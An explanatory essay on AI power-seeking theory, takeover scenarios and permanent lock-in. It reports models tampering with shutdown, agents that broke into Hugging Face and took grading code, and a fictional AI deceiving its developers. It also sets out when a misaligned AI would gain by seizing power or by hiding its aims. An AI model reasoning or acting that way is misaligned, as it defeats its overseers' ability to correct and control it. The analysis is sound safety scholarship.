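*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe made of separate regions. An agent acts in each region, where its actions can use up or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. The agent picks the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

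Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but can collect resources there and eventually recover whatever it uses to do so, as with solar panels that return more energy than they took to make. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every optimal plan involves taking something from the region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

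Their example is a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. One case has two regions of three bits each. The agent scores a point for every 1 in its own region, which starts as 0 0 0. People live in the other region, which starts as 1 0 1.

If the agent leaves the people alone, it can burn one of its own bits to change another, and it scores 1. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can change all of its own and score 3. Its choice depends on how many points it gets for each 1 in the people's region.

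| Points per 1 in the people's region | Agent's region afterwards | People's region afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 | All burnt | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 1 1 | All burnt | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 1 burnt | 1 burnt 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 burnt burnt | 1 1 1 | 7 |

In every row, people who liked their region as it was are worse off. An agent that cares about them slightly still strips the region of its resources, and one that cares a great deal remakes the region to fit its own idea of what is good.

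The model also implies that a powerful AI would take the Earth's resources, even though space has far more energy, if doing so yielded more resources than it used. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. An AI would leave this energy alone only if it valued what was already there, or if people could make taking it use more resources than it yielded.

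The theorems assume an agent that always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit comes close to assuming that it knows everything. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes threats to the agent's survival awkward to model. Other agents appear only through their effects on the results of its actions. A real AI might not see how to take a resource, or might face rivals that want the same resource.

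### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a different model, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A state gives more power if an agent starting there could do well, on average, under many reward schemes.

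Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers. It cares only about where it ends up. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 0.5 on average. Entering the room is worth the larger of two such numbers, which averages about 0.67.

Turner and colleagues don't need the rewards to be random, though. They take any set of rewards and count the ways of assigning them to the states. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways:

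| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |

Four of the six assignments favour staying on. If the room had nine states, nine-tenths of the assignments would. The general theorem is that if one choice offers every option another does, ignoring labels, and possibly more, at least as many assignments favour the first choice as the second.

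The theorems prove less than people sometimes think, because they cover only optimal behaviour in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense would disempower others.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

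In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources would be useful to an AI, and that pursuing them would be rational. Only the second can be used to predict what the AI will do. Gallow gives the example that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Similarly, an AI that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to take over the dairy industry.

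Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational AI would do if its desires were drawn at random. In a one-off choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. He does find that such an AI leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving its current desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

Even the bias towards more choices can make an AI less likely to survive. Gallow describes a game in which an AI can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. If its desires are random and it sticks to its plans, it will probably play, because most possible plans begin with playing.

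Gallow's results for longer sequences of choices are more relevant to resources than his result for one-off choices, because people gather resources to use later. These longer-sequence results partially support Bostrom, since energy and chips usually make more choices possible. The size of the effect remains unknown. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends instrumental convergence against Gallow, concedes that we can't predict behavior from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength.

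Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation. Gallow finds it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This matters for how long an AI's control might last, because an AI that let its goals drift might give up resources it had acquired.

### Random goals and trained systems

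Developers train an AI rather than drawing its goals at random, and training makes some goals far more likely than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this undermines any inference from the counts in Turner's theorem. For example, a man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her is no more likely to harm her just because swapping the values he gives these two outcomes would make him a robber. The same is true if blackmail and murder are added to the possible outcomes, even though most swaps would then make him a criminal.

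Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states and the room still has two, the best state lies in Dreamland in 20 out of 22 cases, or 91% of the time. The theorem's logic then implies that most agents would choose Dreamland, which would give developers an easy solution. But if a capable AI would see that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, only divided into more states, then counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

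This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals. Thorstad's case for optimism on that point is weaker. He notes that language models understand human values much better than the simple programs in older examples. When he gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can answer a question about ethics correctly and still break rules during a long task if its training rewarded results.

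This objection applies less to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which doesn't rely on random goals. The theorem covers any agent that maximises a total and gives too little weight to what people value. The question is then whether training will produce such agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) casts doubt on this, arguing that a truly intelligent agent would balance many values because a single overriding goal would make it less adaptable in an unpredictable world.

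### Some resources or all of them

Thorstad argues that a catastrophe requires AI systems that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Neither Omohundro's reasoning nor the theorems show that most capable agents would go that far. Among people, wanting more money is common, but robbing a bank for it is rare, and trying to rule the world is rarer still. A single strong competing value, such as concern for people's welfare or respect for the law, could stop an agent well before it disempowered humanity.

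Tarsney offers a partial defence of instrumental convergence. He proves that, on certain definitions, power is useful to almost any agent, but also that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without some information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Which option is more useful depends on whether the agent cares more about avoiding one particular outcome or achieving one.

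| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three outcomes and dislikes one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance at the only good one. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both agents' choices.

The ambiguity disappears as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well in that position as in any other, whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less predictive in a world like today's, where no one can get close to such power and trying is dangerous.

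Premise 1 therefore supports the argument about early control of resources in two ways. A large lead would give an AI the means to take resources, and it would also make taking them a better option for AIs with a wider range of goals.

### When trade beats seizure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that a rational AI will trade with people as long as trade brings it more than force would. Let *T* be the value to the AI of continuing to trade, *S* the value of seizing everything, and *p* the chance that a seizure works. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, because people shut the AI down, seizure is better when

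*pS* > *T*

With *S* = 100 and *T* = 30, the AI needs more than a 30% chance of success. An AI that already gets most of what it wants, with *T* = 95, would need more than a 95% chance. One that expected its developers to retrain it next month might have a *T* of only 5, and would then need only a little more than a 5% chance.

Trade with people can benefit an AI even if the AI does everything better than they do, because each side can specialize in what it does relatively well. But the AI has to compare what people would sell it with the land and energy it could use if they were gone. Robots would make human work less valuable to the AI without making the land any less useful.

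A head start over other AIs affects *p*. If several systems are about equally capable, the others could help people resist any one of them, so it would probably do better by trading. A system far ahead of the rest would face no equally capable defender.

The AI's best choice also depends on whether its lead is growing or shrinking. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success now. If it expects this to reach 90% in a year, it does best to wait and behave well. If rivals are catching up and the chance will fall to 10%, it does best to act at once, because 40 is more than the 30 it would get from trade. An AI with a growing lead could therefore behave well for a long time, while one with a shrinking lead could make a rash attempt.

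Cotra warns that misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems' goals differed. In the example, two systems with a 90% chance of succeeding together and an equal split of the gains would expect 45 each, which is still better than 30. Keeping several AI companies level to stop any one from dominating would not prevent such cooperation if their systems were misaligned.

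### What an AI would have to control first

An AI that tries to corner a resource starts without the body, legal rights and bank account that a human leader already has, though it has some advantages that no person has.

| | Human leader | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in action | Others must arrest or kill the leader | Its developers can switch it off or retrain it |
| Owning things | Can sign contracts and hold property | Must act through a person or company |
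| Getting work done | Needs people or AI systems that will obey | Can run many copies of itself |
| Physical labour | Can hire workers | Needs people until there are enough robots |
| Keeping plans secret | Others cannot inspect the leader's mind | Developers can test it and study its internal workings |

An AI would therefore have to secure its own hardware before a mine would be of any use to it. It would need to keep its developers from shutting it down or changing its goals, or run copies of itself out of their reach. It would then need a steady supply of electricity and replacement chips. People make those chips, run the power stations and repair the cooling systems, so an AI that killed or alienated them too early would lose its means of staying in operation.

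A misaligned AI's dependence on people gives them time and leverage, but that dependence shrinks as they automate more work. Unlike a human coup plotter, the AI would need the machines that replace people to obey it and not any person.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes these steps in detail. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its research with a system called Agent-4, which turns out to be misaligned. Researchers find evidence of the misalignment, but in one of the scenario's two endings, the committee in charge decides to continue because a Chinese project is only months behind.

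In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain asks its AI system Agent-4 to help design its successor, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-4 secures hardware for Agent-5 without escaping or seizing a data centre, because OpenBrain runs the new system on its own computers and protects it from intruders. Agent-5 then wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice, and the government relies on it more and more.

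The AI systems gain physical resources next, as governments create special economic zones where AI-directed robots build factories and more robots. The United States and China each hurry because the other is doing the same. Their AI systems eventually strike a secret bargain. The two governments publicly agree to replace these systems with a jointly designed AI meant to keep the peace, but it actually serves the two misaligned systems. In 2030, when the robot economy no longer depends on people, the new AI kills almost all of them and expands into space.

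In this story the AI gains control of land, factories and energy mostly because people hand them over, not because it outbids anyone. Competition between the two countries is much of the reason they do so. That makes the scenario more plausible than one in which an AI takes over the world's mines by hacking. But it depends on officials trusting the successor of a system that researchers had already caught misbehaving, on the misalignment surviving every later inspection, and on a robot build-up far faster than most economists expect. In the other ending, the company pauses, goes back to a more transparent system and aligns its AI, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

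### Evidence from real systems

Simple trained agents have hoarded resources. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Picking up keys had always helped during training, so the agent had learned to value keys for their own sake. Thorstad reasonably replies that the agent was very simple, and that a modern language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

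Some recent models have resisted being shut down in experiments. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, tampered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested whether the models were just trying to finish the job. The resistance vanished once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. This suggests that the models were trying to complete the task more than to survive. Resisting shutdown in order to complete a task is still what the theory of instrumental goals would predict. The result also suggests that developers can sometimes prevent the resistance by adding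 a sentence to the instructions.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined a much larger incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing answer keys. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI adds that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

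In METR's interpretation, the agents sought access to another company's computers because it could help them find out how they were scored. This fits part of Omohundro's claim, since access was a means to another end.

METR's finding is much weaker evidence about lasting control. An agent that wants to know how a test is scored has little use for the access once the test is over. Wanting that information is very different from planning to keep computers, money or energy, or to stop a developer from training different models later.

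Longer tasks could narrow that gap. An agent whose score depends on a year of work would have a reason to keep its access and prevent anyone from interfering with the scoring throughout that year. The evidence for the argument about resources would be stronger if an agent gathered more computing power than its task required, hid it from its developers and kept it after the task ended.

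## What would make control permanent

Premise 4 requires much more than the kind of lasting control a company gets from a five-year contract for memory chips. Control is persistent if it continues for a long time, for whatever reason. It is costly to undo if others could end it, but only at great expense. It is irreversible if nobody has a realistic way to end it, however much they spend. China's hold on rare-earth refining has persisted for years, but other countries could undo it by paying for their own refineries.

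An irreversible act doesn't always bring permanent control. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Nobody could bring the sect back, but the Catholic Church still lost its religious monopoly in western Europe less than two centuries later, when the Reformation began.

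People can hand decisions to machines and still be able to take them back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the danger becomes existential only when people permanently lose the means to challenge those decisions and change the arrangements.

Control can also last forever without being irreversible, since a dictator might be able to give up power on any day but never choose to. For this reason MacAskill prefers the looser definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. For example, if either the United States or China could come to dominate the world, the victory of one might count as lock-in even if its government later changed a great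 deal. Premise 4 requires the stricter sense, in which the leader or its chosen successors stay in control.

### What permanence demands

If a regime has the same chance *h* of losing power every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ

If the chance *h* that the regime ends in any given year is 1%, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. A regime can last forever only if *h* keeps falling fast enough.

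| Yearly chance of losing power | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, halving every century | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the yearly chances add up to 10% in the first decade, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, for a total of 20%. The chance of surviving them all is roughly *e*^(−0.2), or 82%. Half the danger comes in the first ten years, so a regime that gets through its early decades is almost safe.

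In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, discusses societies that stay stable for billions of years. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting one billion years, its yearly risk of ending would have to average about 0.7 in a billion.

MacAskill suggests that a world government very likely to hold power for 10 years could use that time to make itself very likely to last another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this is possible, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

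His scheme depends heavily on what "very likely" means. Twenty-seven such periods, each twice as long as the one before, would span more than a billion years. The government would have a 76% chance of lasting that long if its chance of getting through each period were 99%, but only a 6% chance if it were 90%. Its odds would have to improve from one period to the next for it to have a real prospect of lasting forever.

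The record of Roman emperors gives mixed support to the idea that power becomes safer with time. *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (2016) reports that earlier studies found that the lengths of their reigns fit an exponential distribution surprisingly well. That pattern implies a constant risk, so an emperor in his twentieth year was as likely to lose the throne within a year as one who had just gained it. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) covers only violent deaths and fits a model in which the risk changes direction during a reign and later declines, though emperors still grew old and died.

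### How AI might drive the risk towards zero

*AGI and Lock-in* describes the most detailed mechanism, which MacAskill summarises as follows. A country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. It would then let the AGI govern, or require all police and military AI to obey the constitution and to watch for anyone building disloyal systems. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution.

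Copying could make such an institution more durable than any human one. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and the regime compares all the copies annually and restores the version that most of them share. With three copies, this fails only if at least two are corrupted in the same year, which has a 0.03% chance of happening. With nine copies, the chance of failure is about one in 80 million per year.

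This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently, which is reasonable for damaged hardware but not for a flaw in the original, which every copy would share. If an AGI interpreted the constitution badly in some unforeseen situation, all its copies would do so at once.

Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a weaker effect, since it would keep a ruler alive but not replace his officials with copies of him.

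A regime could also shape the preferences of those it ruled. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. If a dictator designed a contented population, nobody would want to rebel, so the regime would hardly need surveillance.

Until then, rulers would have to rely on surveillance to keep control. Karnofsky argues that no government has ever been able to monitor and control more than a small part of what happens in its society, and that technology has already extended this reach considerably. Emergencies would give rulers a reason to extend it further. If AI made biological weapons easy to build, for example, many people might accept constant monitoring to prevent an attack.

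New technology could also help rebels. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defense of markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, notes that powerful weapons may become cheap enough for ordinary citizens to obtain. Leaders would then have more to fear from their people than they do today.

Rival states are the hardest source of change to remove. Karnofsky thinks technology could do away with ageing, generational turnover, domestic disorder and natural disasters, but he doubts it would stop governments from attacking one another. He sees three ways attacks might still end. One power could get so far ahead that it absorbed the rest, the major powers could divide up space and agree not to encroach on each other, or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack. In the last case, whoever first occupied a star system could keep it.

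Each mechanism depends on technology that does not exist yet.

| Mechanism | What it would prevent | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | Changes of law or purpose | Developers can give an AGI exact goals and check that its successors keep them |
| Undying rulers | Struggles over succession | Mind uploading, faithful AI imitations or an end to ageing |
| Designed populations | Discontent | Precise control over what new minds value |
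| Total surveillance | Secret opposition | AI cheap and reliable enough to watch everyone, and no easy means of evasion |
| No outside competition | Conquest and pressure to change | A decisive lead, enforceable treaties or a lasting advantage for defence |
| Technological maturity | Disruptive inventions | A point at which almost nothing important is left to discover |

The first four mechanisms protect a ruler from people at home but give little protection against a stronger foreign power, so premise 4 also requires an end to outside competition. Goldstein and Salib's main criticism of *AGI and Lock-in* is that it starts from a "dominant institution" with "uncontested military and economic dominance". They point out that no such institution has ever existed, and they see no obvious way for AGI built in liberal democracies to lead to one. MacAskill considers a dominant country or alliance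 reasonably likely, because he expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Much of their disagreement over permanence is therefore about premise 1.

### How earlier monopolies and regimes lost control

Standard Oil refined around 90% of American oil at its height in the late nineteenth century. Its share had fallen to roughly two-thirds by the time the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. New oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had let competitors grow, and demand was beginning to shift from kerosene for lamps to petrol for cars.

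Goldstein and Salib use Standard Oil and U.S. Steel to argue that whoever first captures a resource will not necessarily keep it. Trade moves resources to the people who can make the most of them, and hoarding encourages substitutes. Democracies can also break up a firm that becomes too powerful. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) credits later American regulators with opening markets held by IBM and AT&T, and so helping to make the internet boom possible.

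However, an owner can lose control of a resource without losing wealth. The break-up of Standard Oil made Rockefeller richer because shares in the successor companies rose. Similarly, if an AI leader sold its mines and power stations at a good price, it would no longer control those resources, but it could spend the money on whatever became scarce next.

The East India Company held power for much longer. It received a monopoly on English trade with the East in 1600 and eventually governed large parts of India with its own army. MacAskill, in a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, uses the company as a measure of how powerful AI might make a private organisation. Despite its army, the company still depended on Parliament for its privileges. Parliament opened most of the Indian trade to competitors in 1813 and ended the company's monopoly on trade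 with China in 1833. Many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British Crown took over its territories the following year.

Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, had denounced him. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, loosened the party's grip, hoping to revive a stagnant economy. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, key military units refused to attack the parliament building in Moscow, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

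AI could remove some of these causes but not all of them.

| Cause | Where it mattered | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| New sources of supply | Standard Oil | Only if the leader took those too |
| Changing demand | Standard Oil | Not while technology kept changing |
| Action by a government | Standard Oil, East India Company | Only if the company became stronger than the state |
| Disobedient soldiers | East India Company, Soviet Union | Yes, if obedient machines replaced them |
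| A ruler's death | Soviet Union | Yes, if rulers stopped dying |
| Successors with other aims | Soviet Union | Yes, if AI preserved the original goals |
| A failing economy | Soviet Union | Perhaps |

The economic entry is uncertain because AI could process far more information than Soviet planners did. Goldstein and Salib reply that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit. People can't write down everything they want, but they reveal it by choosing among products at various prices. Goldstein and Salib doubt that an AI planner could discover these preferences without a market. An autocrat could avoid the problem by allowing markets and controlling everything else, though that would let other people grow rich.

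Both companies in the table lost control largely because a government was stronger than they were. Goldstein and Salib expect the same to happen in AI. If a single private company owned all the world's AI labour, they argue, it would be politically easy for a democracy to seize or heavily regulate the company, since most voters would gain. This is a good argument against expecting a company to become permanently dominant by wealth alone. It doesn't apply if the company already controls the government's weapons, or if the permanent ruler is the government itself.

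### Would the winners stay united?

Rulers need supporters, and those supporters can turn on them. Political scientists use the term "winning coalition" for the group whose backing a leader must keep. In an autocracy, this group is small, so the leader can buy its loyalty. A ruler with 100 units to spend could give 20 each to five supporters, but only 2 each to fifty. In a democracy, the coalition is so large that a leader can please it more cheaply with roads, schools and other things that benefit everyone than by paying each member.

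If AI replaced the people who can refuse orders, a ruler might have no coalition left to please. Goldstein and Salib object that AI agents may have goals of their own and would then conflict with leaders much as human supporters do. That would make a ruler's position less secure, but AI systems strong enough to bring down a dictator might keep control for themselves.

A coalition of countries could also split, with some members leaving the others behind. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Under accelerating growth, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and the process could repeat. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

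If it did continue, the group would shrink from 51 to 26, then to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, who could not outgrow each other. If chance decided who stayed in at each round, each of the original 51 would have about a 4% chance of ending up with half of everything and a 96% chance of ending up with almost nothing. The average result would be about 2% of the total, twice what each person started with, so only people willing to risk losing almost everything would accept.

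Davidson gives four replies to his own objection:

- The bloc might simply take the risk, as coup plotters do even though a successful coup encourages the next one.
- A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and its members might reasonably expect that no smaller group would find an equally powerful cause that excluded the others.
- The members might use AI to make a binding commitment never to split.
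- The leader might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

He finds the replies about ideology and government power the most convincing. Shared ideology failed in at least one important case, since the Soviet Union and China were both communist and still became enemies in the 1960s. A government can prevent its provinces from leaving, but people can still fight over who runs it. The reply about commitments assumes that the bloc can already build a treaty-enforcing AI that every member trusts. If it can, the objection largely disappears, but countries would need that AI before they began excluding one another.

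The prospect of permanent control also gives people a reason to resist early. Losers in a democracy accept the result partly because they expect another chance to win. If they believed the next winner would rule for ever, they would have much less reason to accept defeat, and plotters would face their strongest opposition before their control was secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion begins.

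### When resources and rulers change

Control of a resource lasts only as long as the resource matters, and chipmakers might one day abandon gallium as most of them abandoned germanium. Goldstein and Salib add that even someone who owns most of a resource won't have all the new ideas for using it, so other people may collect much of the profit.

MacAskill suggests that control could become permanent because invention may eventually run out. Once society had discovered nearly everything it could, no new technology would upset the existing order, and progress would slow down well before that. But nobody knows whether such a limit exists or how far away it is. Goldstein and Salib cite an argument that working out the basic laws of a field can lead to a surge of inventions, as happened when mathematicians formalised computation. His explanation is also more plausible for some resources than for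 others. It is easy to imagine a substitute for a particular metal, but every industry will need energy and matter of some kind.

Trade might not even out a very unequal division of those basic resources. Suppose two owners each want as much as possible, value each extra unit as much as the last and don't mind waiting. They would have no reason to trade, so the first division would be final. Goldstein and Salib reply that such owners could still specialise. One might become better at propulsion while the other learned to turn matter into computers more efficiently, and both would gain by trading. But an owner who began with 90% of the resources could still have about 90% afterwards.

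Rulers and their successors change too. Hanson thinks MacAskill overstates the importance of immortality. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and people change their minds within a single lifetime. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part that stayed fixed while the rest of the system developed.

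The designers of an AI-enforced constitution could reply that no firm or nation has ever been able to restore saved copies of its founders and ask them whether it had gone astray. This is a real difference, but a regime that forbids its AI to change may fall behind rivals that let theirs improve. It can safely stay the same only if it has no serious rivals, or if defence is so easy that falling behind doesn't matter.

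Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weaker points in his account of the future, but still thinks it becomes more likely over time, because an open society can always close later and might then never reopen. If an open society had a 1% chance per century of becoming locked in, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. But a closed society's chance of collapse compounds in the same way, unless the yearly chance actually falls towards zero.

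## Whether it is a distinct catastrophic risk

Permanent control would be much less alarming if the people holding it were sure to govern well. Premise 5 therefore needs separate arguments that such control would be a catastrophe and that it is a distinct risk.

### The harm a few rulers could do

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar starts from the common-sense intuition that handing the future to a handful of people seems clearly wrong, and says most people would strongly oppose it. She gives this intuition a fair amount of weight and considers her more specific arguments more brittle.

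One of these arguments is that concentrated power could lead to tyranny. Democracies usually keep extremists from committing mass atrocities, because a government needs the support of a large part of the population. The Khmer Rouge had unchecked power and murdered a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Hadshar expects that people willing to seize power will often have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers will lose their reason to serve others once their position is secure.

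Her point about character is weaker for a leader that buys mines and power sites than for one that stages a coup. Buying early takes money and foresight, and the buyer may be no more ruthless than any other business executive. Her point about security applies in full, because a leader that controls what everyone else needs can ignore them, however it gained that control.

Rule by kind people could also waste much of the future's value. Most people would have no say in decisions about their lives, which many philosophers consider bad in itself. Fewer people's values would shape the future, and less disagreement would mean fewer prompts for anyone to reconsider their views. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill similarly argued that society should stay open to moral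 experiments long enough to discover its mistakes.

The number of rulers might matter because a larger group is more likely to include someone who would seriously question their own values. Suppose one person in twenty would do so if given great power. The chance that a single ruler would is then 5%. The chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen rulers would is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. But nobody would choose the rulers at random. If one leader picked the other 24 for their loyalty, the chance might be little better than 5%, and a lone doubter would still have to persuade the rest. Hadshar also allows that rulers who cared about finding out what is right could reflect more than a divided world would, though they would draw on a narrow range of experience.

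Some people might find such a future acceptable. AI could make everyone richer than today's billionaires, if the rulers allowed it. Autocrats repress people partly to protect their own position, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. Hadshar mentions these possibilities but doesn't find them compelling. Much of the disagreement is about values. A rich and peaceful world under permanent rulers might be a success to someone who cares only about material welfare. But it would be an existential catastrophe, in Grey and Segerie's sense, to someone who values self-government or the chance to correct moral mistakes, because humanity could never regain its full potential.

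### The case for a single power

Nick Bostrom made the main argument on the other side in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). He used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a dictatorship or an AI, but also a democratic world government. It could stop wars and arms races because it would have no rivals.

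In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagined a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from materials as common as sand, metal and glass, and somebody would have used one. He argued that the world might need policing good enough to stop any individual and a global authority strong enough to stop any state in order to survive such a discovery.

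This argument depends heavily on how many groups have access. If 1,000 groups could cause a global disaster, each with an independent 0.01% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster within a decade would be about 63%. If only one group had access, it would be 0.1%.

Another reason to favour a single power is that a sole AI developer would have no competitors and therefore less reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar accepts this benefit but replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same dangers without a dictator. Hadshar also argues that the struggle to become the single power might be very dangerous, since every contender would have more to lose and more reason to take risks.

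These considerations fit into one inequality. Let *V* be the chance of catastrophe if power stays divided, *r* the chance of catastrophe while one actor is gaining control, and *t* the chance that its rule then proves catastrophic. Even if it removed every other danger, a single power would be safer only if

*r* + (1 − *r*)*t* < *V*

With *V* at 20%, *r* at 10% and *t* at 15%, the left side is 23.5%, so the single power is the worse option. It would be the better option if *t* were below about 11%. Nobody knows these numbers, and Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentrating power would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall.

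Bostrom himself warned that strong global policing could entrench a totalitarian regime. His argument also does little to justify the leader's power in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, because cornering the supply of chips or power sites doesn't qualify anyone to control dangerous inventions. If the world needs a single authority to do that, countries could create an accountable one by treaty.

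A related dispute began in late 2026 over "handoverism", the view that humanity should give ultimate control to an extremely powerful AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of people working on AI safety support a handover. Amodei had rejected the idea, but Williams thinks Amodei's earlier writing implies it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but thinks every alternative except not building superintelligent AI is either worse or too unstable to last. Even if a company's AI took charge for good reasons, the result would look much like the company taking over the world.

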